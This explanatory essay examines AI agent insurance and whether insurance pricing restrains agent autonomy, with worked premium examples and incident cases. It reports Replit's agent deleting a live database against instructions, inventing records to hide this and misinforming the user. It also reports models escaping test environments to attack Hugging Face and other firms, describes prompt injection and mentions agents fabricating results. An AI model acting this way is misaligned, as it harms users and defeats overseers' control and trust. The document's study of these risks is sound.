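# Insurance for AI Agent Errors and Whether It Restrains Autonomy

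## How business insurance works and what an AI agent can get wrong

Insurance for AI agent errors is business insurance that pays when software acting on a company's behalf makes a costly mistake, such as refunding the wrong customer or deleting a database. Since 2024, some insurers have sold policies that explicitly cover such losses, while others have rewritten their ordinary business policies to exclude them. Meanwhile, businesses are letting agents do more without supervision, and it is unclear whether the cost and terms of insurance give them a reason to hold back.

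### Agents and autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that takes instructions in ordinary language, makes a plan, and acts on it through software tools with little or no human approval. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) defines agents in much the same way and mentions placing orders, moving funds and modifying software as typical actions. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that sells insurance for AI agents, and the three dozen co-authors come from insurers, brokers, universities and AI companies. In the insurance trade, however, an "agent" is a person who sells policies, as defined in the *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. Insurers also don't share a definition of AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* contrasts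 a form that refers to systems using "human-defined objectives" with another that refers to "varying levels of autonomy".

Autonomy is how much an agent may do alone. It can be measured by the agent's permissions, the irreversible actions it can take, and how often a person must approve what it does. For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's email, looks up the order and works out what the shop owes. The shop can set up the agent in four ways.

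| Setting | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Writes a reply and suggests an amount | Corrects the reply, sends it and makes the payment |
| Approval | Prepares the payment | Approves or rejects each one |
| Cap | Pays any refund up to $200 | Decides every refund above $200 |
| No cap | Pays whatever it calculates | Reads the logs afterwards and can switch the agent off |

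The underlying model can be identical in all four rows. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, and that a very capable agent still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The paper's scale has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The capped refund agent sits near the approver level, where the user lists in advance the actions that need a sign-off. The uncapped one is at the observer level, where the user can read a log and switch the agent off in an emergency. Such scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles and cites the levels of driving automation as a later case. *Defining AI Agents*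 (2026), a compendium of definitions, notes that most agents are not fully autonomous.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the range of things an agent has the tools to do. By their definitions, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. Insurance has to consider both, because an unsupervised agent is unlikely to cause large losses if its tools can do little. The measure above therefore includes permissions.

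The settings also limit losses less than the table suggests. A $200 cap applies to each refund but doesn't limit the daily total, so an agent that handles 1,000 requests a day and falls for the same trick in each can pay out $200,000 before anyone opens the log. Human approval can fail too, because a clerk who clicks through hundreds of payments a shift may stop reading them. Feng and colleagues list this "rubber stamping" among the problems designers have yet to solve.

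### What the agent can get wrong

Trout and colleagues sort agent failures into four types, and the refund agent could suffer any of them. In a reliability failure, it invents a refund rule or treats two identical requests differently. In an alignment failure, it pursues something other than what the shop wanted, such as when a manager tells it to keep complaints down and it pays everyone who complains. A security failure might begin with a customer hiding an instruction in an email, which the agent then follows as if the shop had written it (known as prompt injection). Multi-agent failures arise between systems. For example, a second agent that checks the first may simply agree with it, which makes the shop more confident without making it safer.

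Trout and colleagues argue that AI agents differ from older business software and from clerks, both of which also make mistakes. Conventional software mostly does a bounded job the same way each time, while an agent takes open-ended instructions. Clerks can be conned, but a company's clerks do not all change overnight, as its agents do when it updates the model behind them.

### Who loses, and in what way

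Several companies are usually involved in one agent. The foundation model provider, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, trains the general model. A developer builds the refund agent on top of that model and sells it. The shop that uses the agent is the deployer. The injured third party may be a customer or a stranger with no contract with any of these companies. The roles can overlap. For example, a bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both developer and deployer.

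Insurers divide losses by who suffers them. A first-party loss falls on the policyholder's own money, systems, data or reputation. If a shop's AI agent sends $40,000 to people who never bought anything, the shop loses that money even if nobody sues. Liability is what the policyholder owes to others. If the agent publishes a customer's home address and she sues, the shop faces damages and legal fees, and liability insurance typically pays toward both. One mistake can cause both kinds of loss, and some newer policies cover both. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes one for small US businesses, on sale from January 2027, that applies when an AI system exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval.

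A deployer can also lose money when another company's system fails. If the model provider has an outage, the refund desk stops. Insurance for that kind of loss is called contingent business interruption cover, and Trout and colleagues rank it next in importance after first-party and liability cover.

### What a policy contains

An insurance policy is a contract, usually for one year, in which the policyholder pays a premium and the insurer promises to pay for specified losses. The policyholder bears the first part of a loss, called the retention, and the insurer pays the rest up to a maximum called the limit. Before the insurer issues a policy, an underwriter decides whether to take the risk, on what terms and at what price.

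Suppose the shop pays $20,000 for a year of cover with a $1 million limit and a $25,000 retention. The premium is hypothetical, but it is 2% of the limit, which is within the usual range according to one seller. In Expansión's *Ya existen pólizas de seguro para las alucinaciones de la IA* (2026), the head of strategy at Harbor, which sells agent insurance in Mexico, puts yearly premiums at 1% to 5% of the sum insured. If the agent misdirects $150,000, the shop pays $25,000 and the insurer pays $125,000. If it misdirects $1.4 million, the shop pays the first $25,000, the insurer pays $1 million, and the shop pays the remaining $375,000.

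The payout also depends on how the insurer counts losses. In the earlier example of 1,000 bad refunds of $200 each, the insurer owes $175,000 if the refunds count as one loss of $200,000. If they count as 1,000 separate losses, each falls below the retention and the insurer owes nothing. An aggregation clause states what connection makes separate losses count as one, and Trout and colleagues urge insurers to spell this out for AI.

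Policies usually limit what the insurer pays per year as well as per claim. The California Department of Insurance's *Commercial Insurance Guide* explains that once a year's claims use up the aggregate limit on a general liability policy, the insurer pays no more claims until the period ends. Larger companies therefore stack policies, each of which starts paying when the one beneath it reaches its limit. Individual policies for AI errors are still small by corporate standards. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re offers limits of up to $50 million on its policy for mistakes by AI models.

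Exclusions remove particular kinds of loss from a policy. In general liability insurance, the usual ones include war, pollution and intentional injury, according to the Californian guide. Exclusions matter a lot in this type of insurance because it covers every hazard within its scope that the insurer has not excluded. A policy written before AI agents existed can therefore cover an agent's mistake because nobody thought to exclude it. The insurance industry calls this silent coverage, as opposed to affirmative coverage, which explicitly includes AI losses.

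Conditions are duties the policyholder must meet to collect. A common one is reporting a loss promptly. A National Law Review article on healthcare warns that an insurer may also have grounds to rescind a policy, treating it as if it had never existed, if the company misdescribed its use of AI on the application, and that this may happen just when a serious claim arrives.

A claims-made policy, as the NAIC defines it, pays only if the event and the claim both fall within the policy term, so a lawsuit filed two years after the agent's mistake may not be covered. Each year the insurer can also reprice the policy, add an exclusion or decline to renew. Competition limits this freedom in a soft market, when insurers have money to deploy and cut prices and relax conditions to win business. In a hard market, prices rise and terms tighten. Meanwhile, Trout and colleagues note that the length of task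 a coding agent can finish unaided doubles roughly every four months, which is about an eightfold increase between annual renewals.

### Who stands behind the policy

The shop will normally start with a broker, who acts for the buyer and looks for an insurer. The insurer, or carrier, takes on the risk and owes the money when a claim is covered. Between broker and carrier there is often a managing general agent (MGA), a specialist firm with the carrier's authority to accept customers, set terms and sometimes handle claims. MGAs thrive in small, technical lines where carriers lack expertise. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed public material on 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that MGAs dominate the sale of AI-specific cover. So when a customer buys AI cover from a startup, a separate carrier generally pays the claims.

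Much of that capital comes from Lloyd's of London, which is a marketplace, not an insurance company. Groups of investors called syndicates take on the risks there. A firm that writes policies on a syndicate's behalf is called a Lloyd's coverholder and does much the same job as an MGA.

Carriers and syndicates buy their own insurance from reinsurers. A reinsurer may take a share of a whole class of business under a treaty, or a share of one large risk at a time. Reinsurance lets a carrier offer higher limits than its own balance sheet could support, and it gives the reinsurer some influence over what the carrier sells.

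### Where agent losses land

Trout and colleagues find insurers' exposure to agents concentrated in four kinds of policy that businesses already buy:

- Cyber insurance covers data breaches, ransomware, network outages and the cost of cleaning up after them.
- Technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O) covers a technology supplier's liability for mistakes or negligence in its products and services.
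- Commercial general liability insurance (CGL) covers claims that a business's operations or products injured someone or damaged property.
- Directors and officers insurance (D&O) covers claims that a company's leaders mismanaged it or misled investors.

Losses caused by AI agents don't fit neatly into these categories. Leung and colleagues note that lawyers can describe the same AI loss as a cyber incident, a technology error, a professional failure or a crime, and each description leads to a different policy. For example, many cyber policies require unauthorised access to a computer system, and it is unclear whether a stranger gains such access when he only sends an email that tricks the refund agent into paying him. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), cyber insurers spent years settling what counts as a hack, and agents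 have now raised new questions.

The healthcare article describes a hypothetical case in which an AI note-taker inserts a false statement into a patient's record, the physician misses it, and a fatal misdiagnosis follows. If the physician read the note and overlooked the error, this is ordinary malpractice, and the professional liability insurer should pay. If the false note went straight into a prescription order with no human reading it, coverage is uncertain. General liability insurance excludes professional services, and cyber insurance mainly covers breaches, although wordings vary a good deal. The remaining option is the software vendor's errors and omissions (E&O) policy, which presumably covers AI errors, but the vendor's contract may cap what the clinic can recover.

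### The insurer's side of the bargain

Moral hazard, an idea from insurance economics that often comes up in discussions of AI agents, is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. For example, a shop might buy insurance and then raise its agent's cap from $200 to $2,000. Retentions exist partly to counter this by making the policyholder bear part of the loss.

Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to be the most eager to buy insurance when the insurer cannot tell them apart from safer ones. If the insurer charges every shop the same price, the policy is a bargain for shops whose agents pay without checks, and careful shops stay away because they would be overcharged.

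The loss ratio is claims paid divided by premiums earned. An insurer that earns $10 million in premiums and pays $6 million in claims has a loss ratio of 60%. If its expenses are another 30% of premiums, its combined ratio is 90% and it makes an underwriting profit. Above 100%, the insurer loses money on underwriting, though investment income may make up the difference.

Accumulation risk is the chance that one cause produces claims from many policyholders at once. For example, a faulty model update could make thousands of refund agents overpay on the same morning. Trout and colleagues cite a figure that three providers account for over 80% of foundation model deployments.

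Losses that happen together are harder to insure than independent ones. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 loss. It expects to pay $1 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will see about ten claims in a typical year and more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500, so premiums of $1.5 million will cover most years. Now suppose all 1,000 policyholders depend on one model that has a 1% chance a year of failing and causing all of their losses at once. The expected cost is still $1 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $100 million in the other.

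## How an insurance price could restrain an agent's autonomy

Insurance could restrain AI agents by making autonomy more expensive. For example, a refund agent might pay a large sum to fraudsters in a widely reported failure. Insurers would then charge more for agents that pay without approval, and other shops would decide that having a clerk approve refunds costs less than the extra premium. The restraint would last after the news coverage ended because premiums are due every year. Six conditions must hold for this to happen.

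1. The failure costs someone money. If a clerk catches the mistake in time, or the agent only embarrasses the shop, there is little to insure.
2. The loss reaches an insurer. The shop needs a policy that covers it, and the loss has to exceed the retention.
3. The insurer connects the loss to autonomy. If its claims staff record a $150,000 payout simply as fraud, nobody there learns that a person would probably have stopped it.
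4. The insurer charges more for autonomy or offers worse terms, such as a lower limit or an exclusion for payments that no person approved.
5. The deployer notices the difference, and it outweighs the gain from automation. In a large company, the team that sets the agent's permissions may never see the insurance bill.
6. The difference lasts. A competitor can undo it at the next renewal by quoting everyone the same price.

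If each of these six conditions held four times out of five, independently of the others, all six would hold about one time in four. They aren't fully independent, since an insurer that records the causes of losses carefully will probably also price carefully. Still, a paid claim alone is weak evidence that insurance restrains anyone.

An insurer can bypass the first two conditions by raising its price after reading about a competitor's loss, or after testing an agent and watching it fail. Trout and colleagues recommend using test scores as a pricing input because loss records go out of date quickly. But an insurer that charges more because of a test has to defend that price to a customer who has never had a claim and has a cheaper quote.

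### Care that the insurer can see

Shavell's *On Liability and Insurance* (1982) examines how insurance affects the incentive to prevent accidents, both when insurers know how their policyholders behave and when they don't. It concludes that insurance changes the incentive to take care, but that selling it is still socially desirable. Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000) restates the reasoning with a small example.

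Suppose an activity carries a 10% chance of a $100,000 liability, and a $1,000 precaution lowers the chance to 7%. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $3,000 of expected harm. If the insurer can see whether the policyholder takes it, the fair premium for full cover falls by $3,000. The policyholder spends $1,000 to save $3,000, and so takes the precaution even though the insurer would cover the entire loss.

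If the insurer can't see the precaution, the fully insured policyholder pays $10,000 whether or not he takes it, so he has no reason to take it. Shavell's answer is partial cover. If the policy pays only $60,000, the policyholder bears the other $40,000, and the precaution cuts his expected loss by 3% of that, or $1,200, slightly more than the $1,000 it costs. The insurer can then charge for a 7% risk, which makes the premium $4,200. However, a policyholder may be unwilling to bear a share of the loss large enough to make him careful. In general, Shavell finds, people in this position take some care but tend to take too little.

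In a footnote, he describes a third case that may suit AI agents better. An insurer that can't observe care beforehand may be able to check it after an accident, and can refuse to pay if the policyholder didn't do what the policy required. An agent's software can log every payment and approval, so the insurer could ask for the log when a claim arrives instead of watching the refund desk all year. A shop that had switched off approval would be uninsured for the loss that approval was meant to prevent, which could restrain it even if the premium were the same for everyone. However, a log shows that a clerk clicked "approve" but not whether she read anything.

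Partial cover is also less common than the theory predicts. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, started from the observation that physicians' malpractice insurance typically left them to pay little or none of each loss. Her explanation is that courts make mistakes about negligence, so even careful doctors want cover, and that insurers have less incentive to fight a claim when the doctor pays part of it. If liability cover for agents develops in the same way, retentions won't do much to keep deployers careful, and insurers will have to rely on prices and conditions instead.

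### Insurers as private regulators

Shavell's model shows that insurance need not make people careless. In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) go further and argue that it can make people more careful than they would be without it. They argue that insurers already do much of what safety regulators do, and sometimes do it better. A firm that fears a lawsuit may not know what to change. Insurance, they write, converts "the vague threat of liability into a concrete set of harm-reducing measures".

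Their reasons concern information and competition. Courts see only the cases litigants bring, and government agencies inspect a small sample of what they regulate. An insurer collects data from every customer who applies for a policy or files a claim, and it loses money if it judges them badly. In a shorter version of the argument, published by the Cato Institute, they call differentiated premiums insurers' most basic tool for reducing risk and explain that much of the information used to set them comes from long application forms. Insurers can also refuse coverage, coach customers, write private safety codes, fund safety research and contest claims.

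Competition is supposed to sustain this arrangement, because an insurer that demands costly precautions can charge less and so still win customers. Ben-Shahar and Logue accept that the profit motive is "not a panacea" and that insurers' interests sometimes diverge from society's. But the claim that such an insurer can still win customers is at odds with how insurers compete in a soft market.

Lior (2022), in *Insuring AI*, applied these ideas to AI. She argues that insurers can regulate AI by adapting their existing policies, without creating a separate AI policy. She concedes that moral hazard looks worse here than in older lines of insurance, because the risks are less predictable and insured users may feel free to experiment. She replies that policies will exclude reckless behaviour and set safety conditions. She also cautions that research so far doesn't fully support the theory, and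 that insurers often lack the incentive or the ability to regulate well.

She argues that charging by risk changes behaviour only if the price depends on something the policyholder controls, unlike race or gender. Trout and colleagues want insurers to price by the deployer's industry as well as the agent's design and safeguards. A bank can't change its industry to lower its premium, but it can limit the agent's autonomy by requiring approval for large transfers.

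Lior is less convincing on experience rating, which means adjusting a customer's premium based on its past claims. She writes that these adjustments signal precisely which safety measures to take. But a shop whose premium doubles after a bad year learns only that its losses were expensive, not whether to lower the cap, restore approval or change the model, unless the insurer explains how each change would affect the price.

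### A refund desk with two prices

The following numbers are invented. A shop's refund agent could cause a single $2 million loss, for example by paying a fraud ring over a weekend. The chance of this in any year is 0.5% if a person approves each payment and 3% if the agent pays without approval. The insurer covers the whole loss and expects to pay out 60% of its premiums in claims, so it sets the premium at the expected loss divided by 0.6.

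| | A person approves | The agent pays alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a $2 million loss | 0.5% | 3% |
| Expected loss per year | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Premium | $16,700 | $100,000 |
| Premium plus approval, if approval costs $60,000 | $76,700 | $100,000 |
| Premium plus approval, if approval costs $400,000 | $416,700 | $100,000 |

The premiums differ by about $83,300. A shop that spends $60,000 a year on approval will keep it, because dropping it would raise total costs by about $23,300. A shop that spends $400,000 will drop it, because it would save about $316,700 even after paying the higher premium.

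The $60,000 case is more interesting than it looks. Approval prevents only $50,000 of expected losses, so an uninsured shop that cared only about averages would drop it. The insured shop keeps it because the premium also pays for the insurer's expenses and profit, which are proportionally larger on the riskier policy. By the standard of Shavell's model, the shop is spending slightly more on care than the harm justifies. (An uninsured shop that a $2 million loss would bankrupt might keep the clerk anyway.)

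If the insurer instead charges every shop the same, approval no longer lowers a shop's premium. When half the customers require approval, the average expected loss is $35,000 and the flat premium is about $58,300. An uninsured shop would have good reason to pay $40,000 a year for approval, since it prevents $50,000 of expected losses. With flat cover the shop has no reason to pay, so it has less reason for care than if it were uninsured. A retention barely helps. If the shop bears the first $100,000, approval saves it 2.5% of that, or $2,500 a year. As more shops drop approval, claims rise, and the flat premium has to climb towards $100,000.

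The competition that Ben-Shahar and Logue describe could help here. A rival insurer that checks for approval can offer careful shops a price of $16,700 instead of $58,300, so it can spend up to $41,600 per policy on checking before the offer stops being attractive. Smaller policies leave less money for checking. If the possible loss were $100,000 instead of $2 million, the rival would have about $2,100, which might pay for someone to read a questionnaire but probably not for an engineer to test the agent. Competition is therefore more likely to make prices reflect autonomy for large deployers than for small ones.

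Growth can also remove the incentive to keep human approval. Suppose each approval takes a clerk one minute and the clerk costs the shop $40 an hour. Approval then costs $60,000 a year at 90,000 refunds and $400,000 at 600,000. If the premium doesn't depend on the number of refunds, a shop that grows from the first volume to the second will drop approval along the way, although the agent hasn't changed. If the insurer believes that the chance of the large loss rises in proportion to the number of refunds, and charges accordingly, the gap between the premiums with and without approval grows to about $556,000, and the clerks are still worth paying for.

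The gap may also narrow because the agent improves. If a new model cuts the chance of the loss without approval from 3% to 1%, the gap falls to $16,700, which is less than the $60,000 the clerk costs, so the firm would drop the clerk. An insurer that charges by risk can restrain autonomy only while autonomy is riskier than requiring approval, so a "lasting" restraint can't be permanent. Many people would consider this a merit, as long as the insurer is right about the new model.

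### Prices on use, prices on risk and the fear of lawsuits

Several other pressures resemble a price on autonomy, including a price on the amount of AI use. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, separates the decision whether to drive from the decision how fast to drive, and liability can affect both. Handing 100,000 refunds to an agent is like the first decision, and letting it pay them without approval is like the second. Trout and colleagues recommend that premiums track a customer's volume of AI use as well as its revenue or headcount, because use can jump when a company moves from a pilot to full production. If an insurer charged only by volume, a shop whose clerks approve every refund would pay the same as one whose agent pays alone. The premium would give both shops a reason to use the agent less, but no reason to supervise it. If the insurer measured volume by the text the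 model processes, a shop that added a second agent to check the first would pay more.

A price on risk is closer to a price on autonomy, but it can also lead a business to give an agent more autonomy. In the refund example, suppose the shop could cut the chance of the large loss to 0.8%, with no person involved, by spending $10,000 a year on a more reliable model and regular tests. The premium would be about $26,700 and the total cost $36,700, less than half of what the shop pays with a clerk. The insurer would be rewarding safety as Shavell's theory describes, and the shop would dismiss the clerk. Insurers want to limit what they pay out, so they will favour human approval only when it is a cheap way to prevent losses. A discount for certified or well-tested agents therefore doesn't by itself show that insurance limits what agents do alone.

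Fear of lawsuits restrains companies even without insurance. A lawsuit may come years after the decision that caused it, or never, while a premium is due before anything has gone wrong. Insurance also removes much of that fear by promising to pay, though the deployer still bears losses above the policy limit. The net effect on an insured deployer is the restraint the premium adds, minus the restraint that cover takes away. If a company keeps people in charge of its agents because its lawyers worry about court or because it fears bad publicity, insurance is not the cause of that restraint.

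For a company with few assets, the premium can be a much stronger restraint than liability alone. Without insurance, a startup worth $200,000 that runs the same refund agent can't lose more than that, whatever it owes, so approval saves it only 2.5% of $200,000, or $5,000 a year. If it had to insure the full $2 million, and the insurer charged by autonomy, approval would save it $83,300. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concludes more generally that requiring firms to insure tends to improve their incentives when insurers can observe care, and dilutes them when insurers can't.

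The startup wouldn't choose this, because it would pay at least $16,700 a year to protect $200,000. A law or a customer's contract would have to require it. Lior doesn't support a comprehensive compulsory scheme for AI. She expects most businesses that significantly affect the public to buy liability insurance eventually because they are likely to face lawsuits, and she thinks strict liability, under which a firm owes damages even if it wasn't careless, would push them to do so. She may well be right about companies with a lot to lose, but the startup would still have an incentive to go without cover.

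### Insurance as a reason to adopt agents

Insurance could instead lead businesses to give agents more freedom, because it exists to help them take risks they would otherwise avoid. Trout and colleagues call it "the great enabler". They write that marine insurance let smaller merchants trade across oceans, and that electric utilities refused to invest in nuclear power until insurance limited their possible losses. They think fear of losses is holding back AI in the same way. In one survey they cite, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI for fear of errors and malfunctions. In another, more than 90% wanted cover designed for generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it.

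On this view, fear of an uninsured loss currently holds agents back, and a good policy removes that fear. Some of the evidence comes from people who sell such policies, and survey respondents can say yes without committing to anything. But the logic matches Shavell's model, in which people buy insurance because they dislike bearing risk. Lior (2025), in *E/Insuring the AI Age*, likewise describes insurance as necessary both to support innovation and to compensate the people it harms.

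Insurers also have no particular reason to want agents' autonomy restricted. At a 60% loss ratio, the shop in the example that keeps approval leaves its insurer $6,700 a year for expenses and profit, while the shop that drops it leaves $40,000. Lior argues that insurers profit when their customers have fewer accidents, which is true once the year's premium is fixed. But when insurers set the next premium, a riskier customer who pays the right price is at least as good for business as a safe one, provided its losses don't arrive together with everyone else's.

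People who sell insurance for agents tend to promise that it will both restrain agents and encourage their adoption. In Goldman (2025), *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Rune Kvist, who runs the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, says that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". He expects that agents that pass his company's audit could get better terms, much as drivers pay less for cars with airbags. He also says that this will give businesses a reason to adopt agents sooner. Airbags make crashes less harmful without requiring people to drive less, so a similar discount for agents might reduce harm without limiting their autonomy.

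The two promises are compatible. Consider another invented example, with 100 shops. Before insurance, 20 let an agent pay refunds alone, and 80 use it only to draft replies because a $2 million loss would ruin them. Assume that drafting carries no risk of such a loss. An insurer then offers cover for $16,700 if a person approves payments and $100,000 if not. Of the 20 shops whose agents pay refunds alone, 15 can add human approval for $60,000, so they bring back their clerks. Approval would cost the other five $400,000, so they let the agent continue paying alone. Of the 80 shops that used the agent only for drafting, 60 now let it prepare payments for a person to approve.

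| | Drafts only | A person approves | The agent pays alone | Expected $2 million losses per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0.60 |
| Premium depends on approval | 20 | 75 | 5 | 0.53 |
| Flat premium | 20 | 0 | 80 | 2.40 |

Insurance has made 15 shops reduce their agent's autonomy and 60 shops increase it. Among shops whose agents handle payments, the average chance of a large loss has fallen from 3% to about 0.7%. The total number of expected losses has hardly changed, because many more shops now let their agents handle payments, and with slightly different numbers it would have risen. Public data on AI show a similar pattern, though nobody attributes it to insurance. An index that Trout and colleagues built from incident reports roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while their index of AI use grew by about 350% a year, so there were fewer incidents per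 use but more incidents overall. They warn that the data are noisy and cover only a short period.

The last row assumes that the insurer charges one price, and that the same 80 shops still find automation worth paying for after that price rises to $100,000. None of them has a reason to pay for approval. The 60 cautious shops go straight from drafts to letting the agent pay alone, and the expected number of large losses is four times what it was without insurance.

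## Which agent failures become insurance claims

Insurance can restrain AI agents only if their failures cost someone money and the losses reach an insurer. Nobody has publicly reported an insurance payment for any of the well-known failures described below. Insurers learn about these failures mostly from news reports, which aren't enough for underwriters to set premiums.

### From a mistake to a paid claim

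This table gives invented examples of how an agent's mistake can end for a shop whose policy has a $25,000 retention and a $1 million limit.

| Outcome | Example | What the insurer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | A clerk stops a $150,000 payment to a fraudster | Nothing |
| Loss below the retention | The agent overpays customers by $3,000 | Usually nothing |
| Loss the shop absorbs | The agent wrongly pays out $40,000, and the shop doesn't claim because it fears a higher premium | Nothing |
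| Claim denied | The shop claims $150,000 under its cyber policy, and the insurer replies that nobody broke into its systems | The amount and the shop's account of the cause |
| Claim paid | The insurer pays $125,000 of a $150,000 loss | The amount and, if it asks, the cause |

The same mistake by the same agent can end as a near miss if a clerk is watching or a paid claim if not, but the insurer has no record of the clerk. It could still find out that approval works by comparing claims from shops that require it with claims from shops that don't, provided it asked every shop about approval when selling the policy. With the odds in the earlier refund example, an insurer with 100 shops of each kind would expect one claim every two years from the shops that require approval and three a year from the others. It would probably need a few years of claims to rule out luck, and by then the shops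 would be running different agents.

### Air Canada and Replit

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

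The ruling got a lot of publicity for such a small sum. The Washington Post covered it within days, Business Law Today drew lessons from it for companies that use AI, and Trout and colleagues still use it as their standard example of a reliability failure. If Air Canada had a policy with a C$25,000 retention, it would have needed 31 such orders, counted as a single loss, before the insurer paid anything. Legal fees can't have added much, because Moffatt had no lawyer and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada also knew about the problem without an insurer's help. A year before the ruling, one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

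The Air Canada chatbot answered a question and took no action, so the case reveals little about autonomy. Replit's coding agent is a better test. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying the agent out on a project and told it not to change any code without permission. It deleted his live database anyway and, according to Trout and colleagues, invented about 4,000 records to cover this up. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it by hand (Fortune, 2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised him a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. The known losses were some of Lemkin's time and a refund of undisclosed size, and neither Fortune nor NDTV mentions an insurer.

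Replit nevertheless gave its agent less freedom within days. Masad announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which takes away one of the agent's permissions, and improve its recovery tools so that deletions can be reversed. It would also add a mode in which the agent only plans and can't touch live code. That mode is optional, so a user in a hurry can ignore it. Insurance is supposed to produce this kind of restraint, but public embarrassment produced it faster than any policy renewal could have. Insurance would add something if it kept such limits in place after the publicity faded, or if it led other vendors to adopt them before they had a scandal.

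### Wolf River Electric

A much larger sum is at stake in a lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land, former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued it. Wolf River sued Google for defamation on 11 March 2025, blaming the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. It was one of at least six AI defamation suits filed in the United States within two years.

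Estimates of Wolf River's loss vary widely. Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025) put the lost contracts at hundreds of thousands of dollars, while Trout and colleagues put them at tens of millions. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the company is seeking at least $110 million. An underwriter who relied on a press figure could be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. The claim is also stronger than most of its kind. Eugene Volokh, a law professor quoted by Futurism, said that Wolf River claims to have proof of lost business, which most libel victims lack. If the court treats Wolf River as a private party, the company only needs to show that Google was negligent.

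In a similar case, a Munich court held Google directly liable on 28 May 2026 for false statements in its AI summaries, as PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* explains. The court ordered Google to stop making the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and to pay 80% of the legal costs. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that Google would appeal. Neither account mentions damages, so an insurer would have had little to pay apart from legal costs.

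Even a $110 million judgment might never become a claim, since Google could pay it from its own funds. Such a judgment also wouldn't give insurers much reason to charge for autonomy, because the summaries are published text and no person could approve each one at the speed of a search engine.

### Agents that entered outside systems

In July 2026, agents broke into a company's systems, the kind of failure that most worries people who argue for insurance. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other companies, disclosed the break-in on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI system. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, according to Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities without the usual safeguards, and nobody had told them to attack a real company. Rosanes's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents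 expose a gap in cyber coverage* reports that about 700 agents took part. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that some of their agents had left test environments and attacked companies.

These incidents caused no reported damage, according to Claims Journal, but they cost money. OpenAI paused training of its latest models for two weeks and worked with the security firm CrowdStrike to find out what the agents had reached. Hugging Face had to investigate and contain the breach, the sort of expense that cyber insurance normally covers. By late August neither company had disclosed an insurance claim, though either may have made one, since companies seldom announce their claims.

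It is also unclear whether a claim would succeed. Rosanes writes that most cyber policies require an unauthorised person or malicious code that a person deployed, and the Hugging Face breach doesn't clearly fit either. OpenAI's position is no simpler, because standard liability cover assumes that a person or company was negligent. If Hugging Face claimed and its insurer refused to pay, the public might hear about it only if the dispute went to court.

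Most agent failures of this kind are even less visible. In May 2026, METR, an independent AI safety organisation, documented 44 incidents at the major AI developers, including fabricated results and agents that left their test environments. Trout and colleagues describe a close call in a commercial product, where a flaw affected every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce and could have leaked sensitive customer data. They note that security researchers, not attackers, have found most of the documented weaknesses. An insurer that sets prices from paid claims would count none of these, although some proposals would make AI developers pay for near misses.

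### How insurers reacted

The insurance industry began reacting to the breach before anyone had a claim to assess. Wells (2026) reported on 24 July, in *Agentic autonomous AI attacks unlikely to play out well, warns CyberCube*, that executives at CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, expected the new era of autonomous AI attacks to end badly. Ed Ventham, a London cyber broker, was calmer, describing the breach in Insurance Business' *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company* as more an acceleration than a new category of risk. An underwriter wrote in Trium Cyber's *When an AI model went rogue* that the technical details mattered less than what the breach revealed about liability and accumulation risk. In August, *When AI goes off-script*, from the law firm Browne Jacobson, called the breach a clear signal to the insurance market.

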